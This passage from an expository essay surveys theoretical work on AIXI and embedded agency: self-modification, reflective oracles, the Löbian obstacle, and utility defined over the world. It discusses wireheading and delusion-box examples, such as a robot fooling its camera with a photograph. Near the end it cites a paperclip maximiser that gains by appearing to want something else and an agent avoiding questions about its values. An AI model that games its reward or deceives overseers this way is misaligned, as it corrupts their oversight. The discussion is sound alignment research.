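If AIXItl runs on Rob's machine in the obvious way, it reads the input register and writes its actions to the output register. It has no control over the registers that hold its own program, so Omega never finds the program it is looking for, and Rob never gets the $100. Larger values of $t$ and $l$ don't help, nor does repeating the game many times. Even the uncomputable AIXI would fail, while a short fixed program with no intelligence can win.

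Unlike the robot in the radioactive room, AIXItl could predict Omega perfectly and still lose, because it can't take the action it needs. Some commenters therefore blamed the connection between AIXItl and the robot, arguing that AIXItl could make the trade if the designers let it write to all the registers. Soares replied that the machine would stop being AIXItl after its first rewrite, and theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply to it.

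One commenter proposed a workaround. In each step, AIXItl outputs a program for the robot to run. A wrapper saves a copy of AIXItl, runs the program, and restores the copy. The wrapper accepts only programs that are sure to finish and can't touch the saved copy. AIXItl could then satisfy Omega, since installing a simple program for one step would be an ordinary action. But as the commenter conceded, AIXItl would still not understand that it could die, and it would have no control over the saved copy. The scheme would fail if Omega required the register holding the copy to be empty.

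Others objected that people couldn't win the game either, since nobody can turn their brain into a fixed list of commands at will. Soares thought an ideal agent should be able to do better. He claimed only that AIXItl is not the best possible program once it is part of its environment, and several of his critics agreed.

In another example from Soares, a box holds ten prizes, and an agent can either take one or crack the box open and take them all. Cracking it takes so much computation that the agent would heat up, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects the heat. Soares argues that AIXI can't handle this because it doesn't represent itself as running on hardware. Wyeth finds the example unconvincing, because an approximation of AIXI that controls which computations its hardware runs can learn that some of them produce heat, just as it learns the effects of any other action. Wyeth considers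 the test unfair to an approximation that lacks this control.

### Could experience teach it to avoid harm?

An agent can avoid damage without understanding it. A trainer could give AIXI a low reward whenever it came close to something dangerous, and AIXI generalises from examples very well. A critic would answer that it might generalise to the wrong thing. If a low reward always comes after the trainer's hand moves towards a button, the simplest explanation may be that the hand causes it. AIXI would then expect the edge of a cliff to be harmless when nobody was watching. It might also test whether there was a large reward at the bottom, since small punishments near the edge aren't evidence of a permanent loss beyond it.

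A guardian could instead physically prevent the agent from harming itself until it had learned enough. Commenters who favoured this pointed out that the difficulty isn't peculiar to AIXI, since children need the same kind of supervision. No learner can be sure of avoiding a permanent mistake if nothing in its experience or prior indicates the danger.

According to one commenter's rough summary, Hutter doesn't expect the problem to matter in practice, because an agent can learn about itself by watching its own body through its camera. This would give AIXI a good model of most of its hardware, but perhaps not of the part that produces its actions, which is the part at issue. A trained approximation of AIXI could probably avoid familiar dangers. It is much less clear whether it could foresee the effects of the first serious change to its own program, and no one in the discussion offered a proof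 or an experiment to settle this.

### What Wyeth and Hutter prove

The most direct way to include AIXI in its own model of the world is to have it predict its actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI. Its hypotheses $\nu_i$, with prior weights $w_i$, assign probabilities to whole sequences of actions and percepts. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, it predicts the next percept $e$ by

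$$\xi(e \mid h a) = \sum_i w_i(h a)\,\nu_i(e \mid h a), \qquad w_i(h a) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h a)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(h a)}$$

and then plans in the same way as AIXI. The difference is that the agent's own actions now count as evidence. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. On one, the agent presses a certain button with probability 0.9 and the button pays 1. On the other, it presses with probability 0.1 and the button pays nothing. Joint AIXI expects 0.9 from pressing, because pressing is itself evidence for the first hypothesis. AIXI, whose hypotheses don't predict its actions, expects 0.5.

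Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that joint AIXI would fail. Its actions are no more computable than AIXI's, so none of its hypotheses correctly describes the whole sequence. Wyeth and Hutter could not find a useful guarantee about the actions, so they consider the worst case, as if an adversary had chosen the actions.

Their main negative result is that joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment, which returns each action as the next percept. For some sequences of actions, it never learns this rule, and the probability it gives to the correct percept keeps falling below some fixed number less than 1. If that number were 0.99, a thousand such lapses would reduce the probability of the whole sequence of percepts to at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and further lapses would push it toward 0. AIXI's own prior can't fail like this. If the shortest program for the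 rule were 10 bits long, the weight of the correct percepts would never fall below 1/1024.

Missing probability is partly responsible. If we rescale joint AIXI's predictions so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols sum to 1, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment that it can represent and that never stops, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

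These theorems are weaker than the informal criticisms. The harmful action sequences exist, but joint AIXI might never choose them, so we don't know whether it would behave badly in practice. The theorems are also about predicting percepts, so they don't show that AIXI would let its hardware overheat or leave its code unprotected.

Orseau and Ring depart further from AIXI. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), they make the agent's memory part of the environment, and in another model they treat the whole agent as bits in the environment's computation. Wyeth and Hutter think this second model may include every problem of embedded agency but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

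### Reflective oracles

For an agent to be one of its own hypotheses, the hypotheses have to be able to answer questions about programs that ask the same kind of question. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, use a reflective oracle for this. It is an imaginary device that any program can consult, and it answers questions of the form "Does program $T$, given input $x$, output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" The program $T$ may consult the oracle too. The rules are:

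- If $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, the oracle answers yes.
- If $T$ outputs 0 with probability greater than $1 - p$, the oracle answers no.
- In all other cases, the oracle may answer either way or at random.

Letting the oracle answer at random prevents contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would be wrong too. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and neither rule requires a definite answer.

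An agent can choose between two actions by asking the oracle, in effect, which has the higher expected utility. If they tie, the oracle may return either. The agent is then itself a program that consults the oracle, and its hypotheses cover all such programs. Leike and colleagues prove that a class of policies built this way contains the best policy for an agent whose prior covers that class.

Adding a reflective oracle to AIXI gives an agent called reflective AIXI. Unlike the original AIXI, it can correctly represent another reflective AIXI in its environment, including one that might take over from it. At least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program could approximate the agent's behaviour and keep improving the approximation. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach to embedded agency excellent and perhaps underappreciated.

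Reflective AIXI does not yet account for self-improvement. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that these agents still need unlimited processing power and know all the consequences of their beliefs. Such an agent has nothing to gain from a faster processor or a better algorithm, the changes that would help a real machine most. Wyeth and Hutter also say it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat recursive self-improvement.

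An agent that has the right hypothesis may still not learn it. Leike and colleagues note that the agent may explore too little where mistakes can be permanent, like the survival agent that never retried a suspect action.

### Predicting one's own actions

Reflective AIXI can represent agents like itself, but it still plans its later actions on the assumption that it will choose the best ones. Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), predicts them instead. It has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. It updates the first using its percepts and the second using its actions. If $\psi$ is its current prediction of the environment and $\zeta$ its current prediction of its own policy, it chooses

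$$a_t = \arg\max_a\, Q^{\zeta}_{\psi}(h a)$$

Self-AIXI picks the action that will turn out best if it then behaves as it expects to. The ignorant agent assumed that its present policy would continue, whereas Self-AIXI learns from experience how it tends to act. If it sees that it hits the wall in half of its visits to radioactive rooms, it can learn to value those rooms at 0.5 and stay out.

An agent's readiness to doubt its own future behaviour protects the robot from radiation, but it can also make an agent distrust itself for no good reason. Wyeth illustrates this with an agent that wants to reach another island. It swims very well, but after jumping into the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the island is worth 1, staying put 0.4 and drowning 0. If the agent gives itself only a 0.3 chance of swimming after it jumps, jumping is worth 0.3 by its own estimate, so it stays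 put. It would in fact choose to swim, since 1 is more than 0, but it never jumps and so never finds out. An agent that planned its later actions as AIXI does would jump and swim.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI becomes optimal under certain assumptions, one of which is that its own policy is among its hypotheses. They gave no example of such a set of hypotheses, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs one with reflective oracles. Another assumption restricts what the agent expects of itself after actions it doesn't take. Wyeth argues that this practically assumes the conclusion, because it is like knowing that you would swim if you jumped in, though you have never jumped.

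Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove a similar result without that assumption for a version of Self-AIXI that occasionally acts at random. If the agent randomly jumps in 1% of the cycles it spends on the shore, it has a 95% chance of jumping at least once within 300 such cycles, and it can then learn that it swims.

However, Kim and Lee's standard of optimality compares the agent with the best policy available in whatever situation it has reached. An agent that drowned while exploring would meet the standard, because no policy could do better from there. The same is true of an agent that erased its own program by a random action, so the theorem does not rule out harmful self-modification.

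Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, combines ideas from joint AIXI, Self-AIXI and reflective oracles. It has a single set of hypotheses about both actions and percepts, and chooses the action after which it expects the most reward. Wyeth considers a process in the environment that corrupts the agent's actions. If programs with access to the oracle can compute the environment, the agent's policy and the corruption, and every action always has at least some fixed chance of occurring, the agent's estimates approach the true values of its actions, including the effect of the corruption on its later behaviour. So the robot would learn what radiation does to it without a special patch. The result covers corruption that the agent has repeatedly experienced, which is different from working out in advance what a new program would do.

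Wyeth also tried to prove that an agent which is nearly certain it will keep following its own rule will behave almost optimally. He added a note saying that the proof is broken, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated. The agent may undervalue actions its rule never takes. In the two islands example, suppose the agent is 99% sure that it follows a rule that tells it to stay put, but to swim if it ever finds itself in the water. Jumping would prove that it wasn't following the rule, so only the remaining 1% of its beliefs count when it predicts what would happen after a jump. If it predicts from those that it would sink, it values jumping at 0 and stays put, as the rule says.

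### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) makes the agent part of every hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes how the environment and the agent develop together, including how the agent learns. The paper uses reflective oracles to ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses. In principle, such an agent can represent a world in which a hot room changes the agent's program, or one in which another machine runs the same program.

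Meulemans and colleagues consider Self-AIXI a decoupled agent because it starts with independent beliefs about itself and its environment. In their framework, what an agent learns about one can be evidence about the other from the beginning. A universal prior favors this because similar agents take fewer bits to describe together than unrelated ones. If describing one agent takes 100 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 200, but describing an agent and its copy might take only 110. That 90-bit difference makes the prior weight of the agent and its copy $2^{90}$ times larger.

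This can change how the agent treats its copies. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent assigns probability $q$ to the other player making the same choice, it expects $2q$ from cooperating and $3 - 2q$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $q$ is above 0.75. A decoupled agent treats the other player's choice as independent of its own, so it always expects to gain 1 by defecting.

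The difference may matter less in the long run. Wyeth shows that, with reflective oracles, Self-AIXI's separate hypotheses and his own joint ones give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. Self-AIXI could therefore learn, over a long interaction, that its actions and its environment are connected. An agent's starting beliefs matter most when it first meets its copy.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents end up close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs about the universe and itself. An agent in such an equilibrium can still have false beliefs about actions it never takes. The result is about how agents predict and respond to one another, and doesn't cover which rewrites of its own program an agent would accept.

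### Approving a successor by proof

An agent that insists on proof before it accepts a successor has a further problem, even if it can represent the successor perfectly. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, consider an agent that takes a safe default action unless it can prove, in a formal theory $T$, that another action has at least as much expected utility. If the other action installs a successor that checks its own actions in the same way, using the same theory, the agent would like to prove in $T$ that whatever the successor proves in $T$ is true. Löb's theorem implies that no consistent theory of this kind can prove this about itself in general, so the agent can't use this argument to approve even an obviously safe rewrite. This is called the Löbian obstacle. Adding trust in the successor as an axiom makes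 the theory inconsistent, and the agent can then justify absurd behaviour. For example, an agent that wants a button to be pressed eventually could decide to wait because its successor will either press the button or have a proof that it will be pressed later. Every successor could reason the same way, so the button would never be pressed. The agent can avoid this by giving each successor a slightly weaker theory, but this limits the number of rewrites it can justify. If it starts with the seventh theory above the basic one, it can justify only seven. There is also an endless series of theories in which an agent using one theory can trust a successor using the next about a limited class of statements, such as "the AI does not destroy the world in the first $n$ steps" for every $n$. This allows any number of rewrites in Fallenstein and Soares's model, but they could not extend their proof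 to Gödel machines.

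## Does a utility function over the world remove the problem?

The gardening robot would leave its garden for a screen because its utility function depends only on its percepts. The natural fix is to define the utility function over the world, including the garden. The robot would still learn only from percepts, but it would use them to work out what the world is like, and then score the world.

Suppose a robot has to guard a diamond and watches it through a camera. If the robot stands guard, thieves still get the diamond 10% of the time and the camera shows this, so guarding is worth 0.9 whether utility depends on the real diamond or on the camera image. The robot could instead hang a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens and leave. The camera would then always show a diamond, even though thieves would always get the real one.

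| Action | If utility depends on the camera image | If utility depends on the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hang up the photograph | 1 | 0 |

The new utility function reverses the choice. But the robot knows about the diamond only through its camera, so it scores its model of the world, which can be wrong. Let $p$ be the probability the robot gives to the hypothesis that the diamond is safe whenever the camera shows a diamond. The photograph is then worth $p$, and the robot hangs it up if $p$ is above 0.9. In a model with a single variable for "diamond on camera" and "diamond in the room", $p$ is 1, so the robot hangs up the photograph as before, but believes that it is protecting the diamond.

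### Hibbard's two steps

*Model-based Utility Functions* calculates utility in two steps. The agent begins by finding the program that best explains its history $h$:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ would produce the percepts in $h$ in response to the actions in $h$, and $\rho(q)$ is the program's prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. The programs can include chance, so a single one can describe a noisy world. Call the winner $q_0$. The agent then scores the internal states of $q_0$:

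$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Each $z$ is a possible history of those internal states. The percepts usually leave some doubt about which one occurred, so the agent averages over the possible histories.

Hibbard arrived at this by thinking about his dogs. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. He based that judgment on his model of the dogs, although he had built the model from observations.

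In one of his two examples, the environment contains a bit that keeps its value for four cycles and then takes a new random value. The agent can see the bit but can also overwrite what it sees, as in a small version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its previous action matches the bit's current value.

The agent first has to learn that the bit is distinct from its percept, which it can do by experimenting. If it overwrites the percept for a cycle or two and then stops, the old value comes back. Something other than the percept must have stored that value, so the agent's model needs a variable for it. A separate utility function motivates the agent to learn the model during a training period. The agent then switches to its permanent utility function, which refers to "the environment variable that is observed", and matches this description to the variable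 it has found.

An agent that watches the bit can predict it in three cycles out of four and has to guess in the other, so it averages (3 × 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it permanently overwrites its percepts, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves its percepts alone. If its utility depended on matching the percept instead of the bit, it could set each percept equal to its last action and average 1.

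In the other example, the agent never sees one variable but can infer it from two that it does see. The environment follows a fixed pattern, with a 1% chance of a disturbance in each cycle. An agent that blinded itself could keep predicting for a while, but the disturbances would add up, and after 100 cycles its predictions would be right only about 66% of the time.

In both examples, the agent avoids delusion because it needs accurate information to act well. Hibbard points out that this reason disappears in a deterministic environment, where an agent that already has an accurate model gains nothing from further observations. This is harmless if the model is accurate, but an agent that stopped observing couldn't discover that its model was wrong. Hibbard acknowledges that he has only two examples and no proof that a broad class of agents avoids delusion. He does prove, under the assumptions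 discussed earlier, that an agent of this kind won't later replace its utility function with one that would make it delude itself.

The history determines the model, and the model determines the utility, so $u(h)$ is still a history-based utility function. The agent therefore still can't favour a garden over a screen that always gives the same percepts. But it can now take its own interference into account, because the history includes its actions. For example, it can treat an image of a diamond differently if it has just hung a photograph in front of the lens.

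### Moving utility inside the sum

Mennen's variant stays closer to AIXI. The program that the world runs on and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, so Mennen makes these the arguments of the utility function. AIXI's formula appears to have no place for such a function, because it adds up the programs' weights first and multiplies by the rewards afterwards. But all the programs in that sum produce the same percepts, and so the same rewards. We can therefore move the rewards inside the sum without changing anything, and then replace them:

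$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m}\;\; \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} u(q, a_{1:m})\; 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The function $u(q, a_{1:m})$ assigns a value to the whole history that program $q$ produces when the agent takes actions $a_{1:m}$, including events the agent never observes. Mennen assumes that $u$ is bounded.

This agent takes every program that fits the history into account, whereas Hibbard's relies on the most probable one, so the two can act differently. Suppose the diamond robot gives a probability of 0.55 to the hypothesis that the photograph keeps the diamond safe, which makes it the likelier of two hypotheses. Under Mennen's formula the photograph is worth 0.55, and the robot stands guard because it would hang the photograph only if the probability were above 0.9. Under Hibbard's, the robot acts as if the likelier hypothesis were certain, so it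 values the photograph at 1 and hangs it up.

In 2013, Heinisch compared Mennen's kind of utility function with the history-based kind she had used before, and proved that they can express the same preferences. To turn Mennen's into a history-based function, we average over the programs that fit the history:

$$u(h) = \frac{\sum_{q \text{ fits } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,u(q, a_{1:m})}{\sum_{q \text{ fits } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

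In the example, this gives the history with the photograph a utility of 0.55, and an agent with that function makes the same choices. So the new formula doesn't allow any new behaviour, but it does help the person who writes the utility function.

A designer who assigns utilities directly to histories has to guess how each history would come about. Heinisch imagines designers who give high utility to the actions and observations associated with rescuing a damsel in distress, overlooking that the agent is much more likely to produce such a history by playing Super Mario. She calls this kind of mistake a "Save the princess" scenario. With a utility function for each environment, the designers can score a real rescue and a video game separately and use the prior to estimate which is happening. Converting these functions into one over histories requires dividing by the universal prior, which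 no program can calculate, so a utility function that a program can approximate from below may lose that property. For this reason, Heinisch tentatively preferred to define utility for each environment.

### Who says what counts as delusion?

Heinisch also proved that an agent with a well-specified utility function won't build a delusion box. The proof assumes that the designers have identified every environment in which a certain action builds a box, and have set the utility of taking that action in those environments to 0. The agent then takes the action only if it yields enough utility in other environments that seem likely. The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption.

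She had already raised the difficulty in the comments on Mennen's post. She argued that his formula solves wireheading only if someone can specify which environments contain delusion boxes or deluded agents, which she considered the same problem in different words. Mennen replied that specifying this sounded fairly straightforward for AIXI. He said that some programs imitate another program's communication with the agent while doing something else in the background, but AIXI considers both the imitating program and the one it imitates.

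Mennen's reply works if $u$ can interpret the programs. A function that counts diamonds needs no list of forbidden tricks, because a program in which thieves have taken the diamond scores 0 whatever the camera shows. But the programs are difficult to interpret. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains that we know what a program's output means, because it has to match the webcam's bits, but that there is no general rule for finding diamonds in the program's internal workings. A successful program might simulate a huge universe in which an intelligent civilisation evolves and then starts predicting the webcam's bits. To count the diamonds around the agent, the utility function would have to find this civilisation and decode its thoughts, which would succeed only if the civilisation had calculated how many diamonds there were.

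Hibbard is more optimistic because he doesn't ask for a rule that covers every program. In his proposal, designers supply descriptions, such as a person's name, address and photograph, and the agent searches its model for something that fits. If nothing fits, the agent fails or keeps searching. He concedes that this requires prior assumptions about the environment and won't work in an arbitrary one, but he thinks designers know enough about the physical world to write usable descriptions. He adds that other approaches need assumptions too, because a reward is useful only if it accurately reflects what the agent should be doing, which is already a lot to know about an environment.

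That seems a fair answer for familiar objects, but a description can fit the wrong thing. The diamond robot's model might contain one variable for the diamond and another for the image, and the two might agree throughout training. If the agent matches "the thing that looks like this" to the image, it will hang up the photograph, even though its utility function is nominally about the world.

### When the evidence can't decide

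Even if $u$ evaluates every program correctly, two programs that produce the same percepts can describe different worlds. An agent whose utility depended only on percepts could ignore the difference, but under Mennen's formula the robot's choice may depend on which program is shorter.

Suppose the robot would have to glue the photograph on, so that it could never check behind it. Two programs give the same percepts whatever the robot does, but after the gluing the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. If the program with the safe diamond is 3 bits shorter, it has a probability of 8/9, or about 0.89, and the robot stands guard. If it is 4 bits shorter, its probability is 16/17, or about 0.94, and the robot glues the photograph on. No later observation can correct a mistake. Using a different universal machine could easily change the difference in length by a bit, so whether the robot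 guards the diamond might depend on a choice the designers made for convenience.

People are in much the same position. The traveller can't rule out that all her letters are perfect forgeries, but she sensibly gives this little weight because it requires a more complicated explanation. The objection also applies only to worlds that no action could tell apart. If the robot can take the photograph down, the programs predict different percepts, and the robot can find out which program is right. So the repair gives the agent a reason to try to get the facts right, though it doesn't guarantee that the agent will succeed.

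### When the real world isn't a hypothesis

To make the programs readable, we could restrict the agent to hypotheses in a format we understand. Arbital describes such an agent, called AIXI-atomic. Its hypotheses are all universes of classical atoms, as physicists imagined them before they knew about nuclei, and it knows how each would produce its webcam data. Counting diamonds is now easy, because the utility function only has to count carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.

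Our universe, however, isn't made of classical atoms. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that carbon atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses contains atoms with parts. The simplest remaining explanation is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamonds in the universe outside the computer. Nobody knows what it would do in practice, but we have no reason to expect it to make the diamonds we wanted. It behaves exactly like an agent that considers quantum universes possible but is indifferent to everything in them.

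A broader set of hypotheses reduces this risk, but the set may still exclude the real world, as it would if that world contained a machine running AIXI. AIXI can then use only approximations. Those that predict its percepts well gain weight, but they may still be wrong about the number of diamonds.

Hibbard responds to worries about inaccurate models by pointing out that such models cause much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. An agent could learn to avoid such mistakes by watching what happens when someone else pulls the trigger. But if a model is wrong only about things the agent never observes, its predictions can all come true, and the agent will have no reason to revise it.

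### When the model changes

If the agent does find a better model, that model may not contain the things in the old one that its utility function refers to. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of states and objects that make up a model. In his example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, its goal is no longer defined.

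AIXI doesn't have this problem, because its utility function is defined over percepts, and the possible sequences of percepts stay the same however much the agent's picture of the world changes. De Blanc still rejects this solution, because a reward is only a stand-in for the changes we want in the world, and the agent may manipulate whatever supplies the reward.

He proposes a translation. If $u$ scores the states of the old model, and $\phi$ is a map that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, then the agent can score a new state by the average utility of the old states it maps to. To choose $\phi$, he looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that allow either model to stand in for the other. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ be the old and new models' predictions of how action $x$ changes the state. The maps should satisfy

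$$\phi^{-1}\, T_0^x\, \phi \;\approx\; T_1^x$$

as closely as possible. The agent translates a new state into old terms, predicts the result of the action with the old model and translates back, and this should agree with the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will sense.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten runs of a simple search program gave this map:

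| New square | Old square |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability of about 0.5 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right-hand end of the new corridor gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as common sense suggests. The translation is less intuitive for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square, the second square of the new corridor would get a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, although the original goal did not define partial achievement.

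De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, it assumes the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and it takes too much computation for large models.

It also can't recover a distinction that the old model didn't make. Suppose the diamond robot starts with a model that has one state for "diamond" and one for "no diamond", then learns that a photograph can produce an image of a diamond. Both the photograph and the diamond produce the image that goes with the old "diamond" state. A map that favours agreement about what the robot senses will therefore tend to send both to that state, and the photograph will inherit a utility of 1. Learning about photographs would then not make the diamond any safer.

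Arbital uses the term "utility rebinding" for the task of attaching old values to a new model, and says that nobody has a formula for it. This is hard partly because the facts may not determine the answer. An agent that values diamonds and then discovers neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has a heavier nucleus, counts as carbon. The agent could ask its programmers, but if it defined programmers as things made of carbon atoms, it may no longer be able to identify them either. A real agent would probably face the problem well before it discovered any new physics, since switching to a more efficient way to represent diamonds could cause it.

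### Failures that remain

When the agent's model is good enough, a utility function over the world deals with corrupted inputs. It also helps with the question of which inputs are "my inputs". A goal of keeping a particular diamond safe doesn't refer to any reward wire, so an exact copy of the robot would pursue the same goal, unless the designers had specified the diamond with a phrase like "the diamond in front of me".

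A moving horizon is a separate problem, since it causes the same inconsistency whether the agent counts rewards or diamonds. Counting the whole future causes other difficulties. In one of Mennen's examples, an agent outputs a, b or c in each cycle. An endless run of a's is worth 1. If the first letter other than a is b, in cycle $n$, the result is worth $1 - 1/n$, and if it is c, the result is worth −1000. An agent that trusts its later selves outputs a forever. But if it has a one-in-a-million chance of outputting c by mistake in each cycle, waiting lowers its expected utility by about 0.001 per cycle, and it should output b at around cycle 32. The agent's best plan therefore depends on how reliable it expects to be, which a utility function over the world doesn't specify.

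Defining utility over the world also does not remove the difficulties of learning what to value. Armstrong's agent that could bake cakes or cause deaths already cared about real cakes and deaths, but it still had a reason to avoid asking which was right. The paperclip maximiser of Miller and colleagues wanted actual paperclips, but it could gain by visibly becoming an agent that wanted something else.

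Finally, the programs in Mennen's formula still receive the agent's actions from outside, as AIXI's do, so the formula can't represent a change to the agent that computes it. Hibbard suggests including the agent's own implementation in its model, so that the agent could predict the effects of adding computing power or better sensors. His two example agents learn how their actions affect what they observe, but neither has a model of the machine that chooses those actions.
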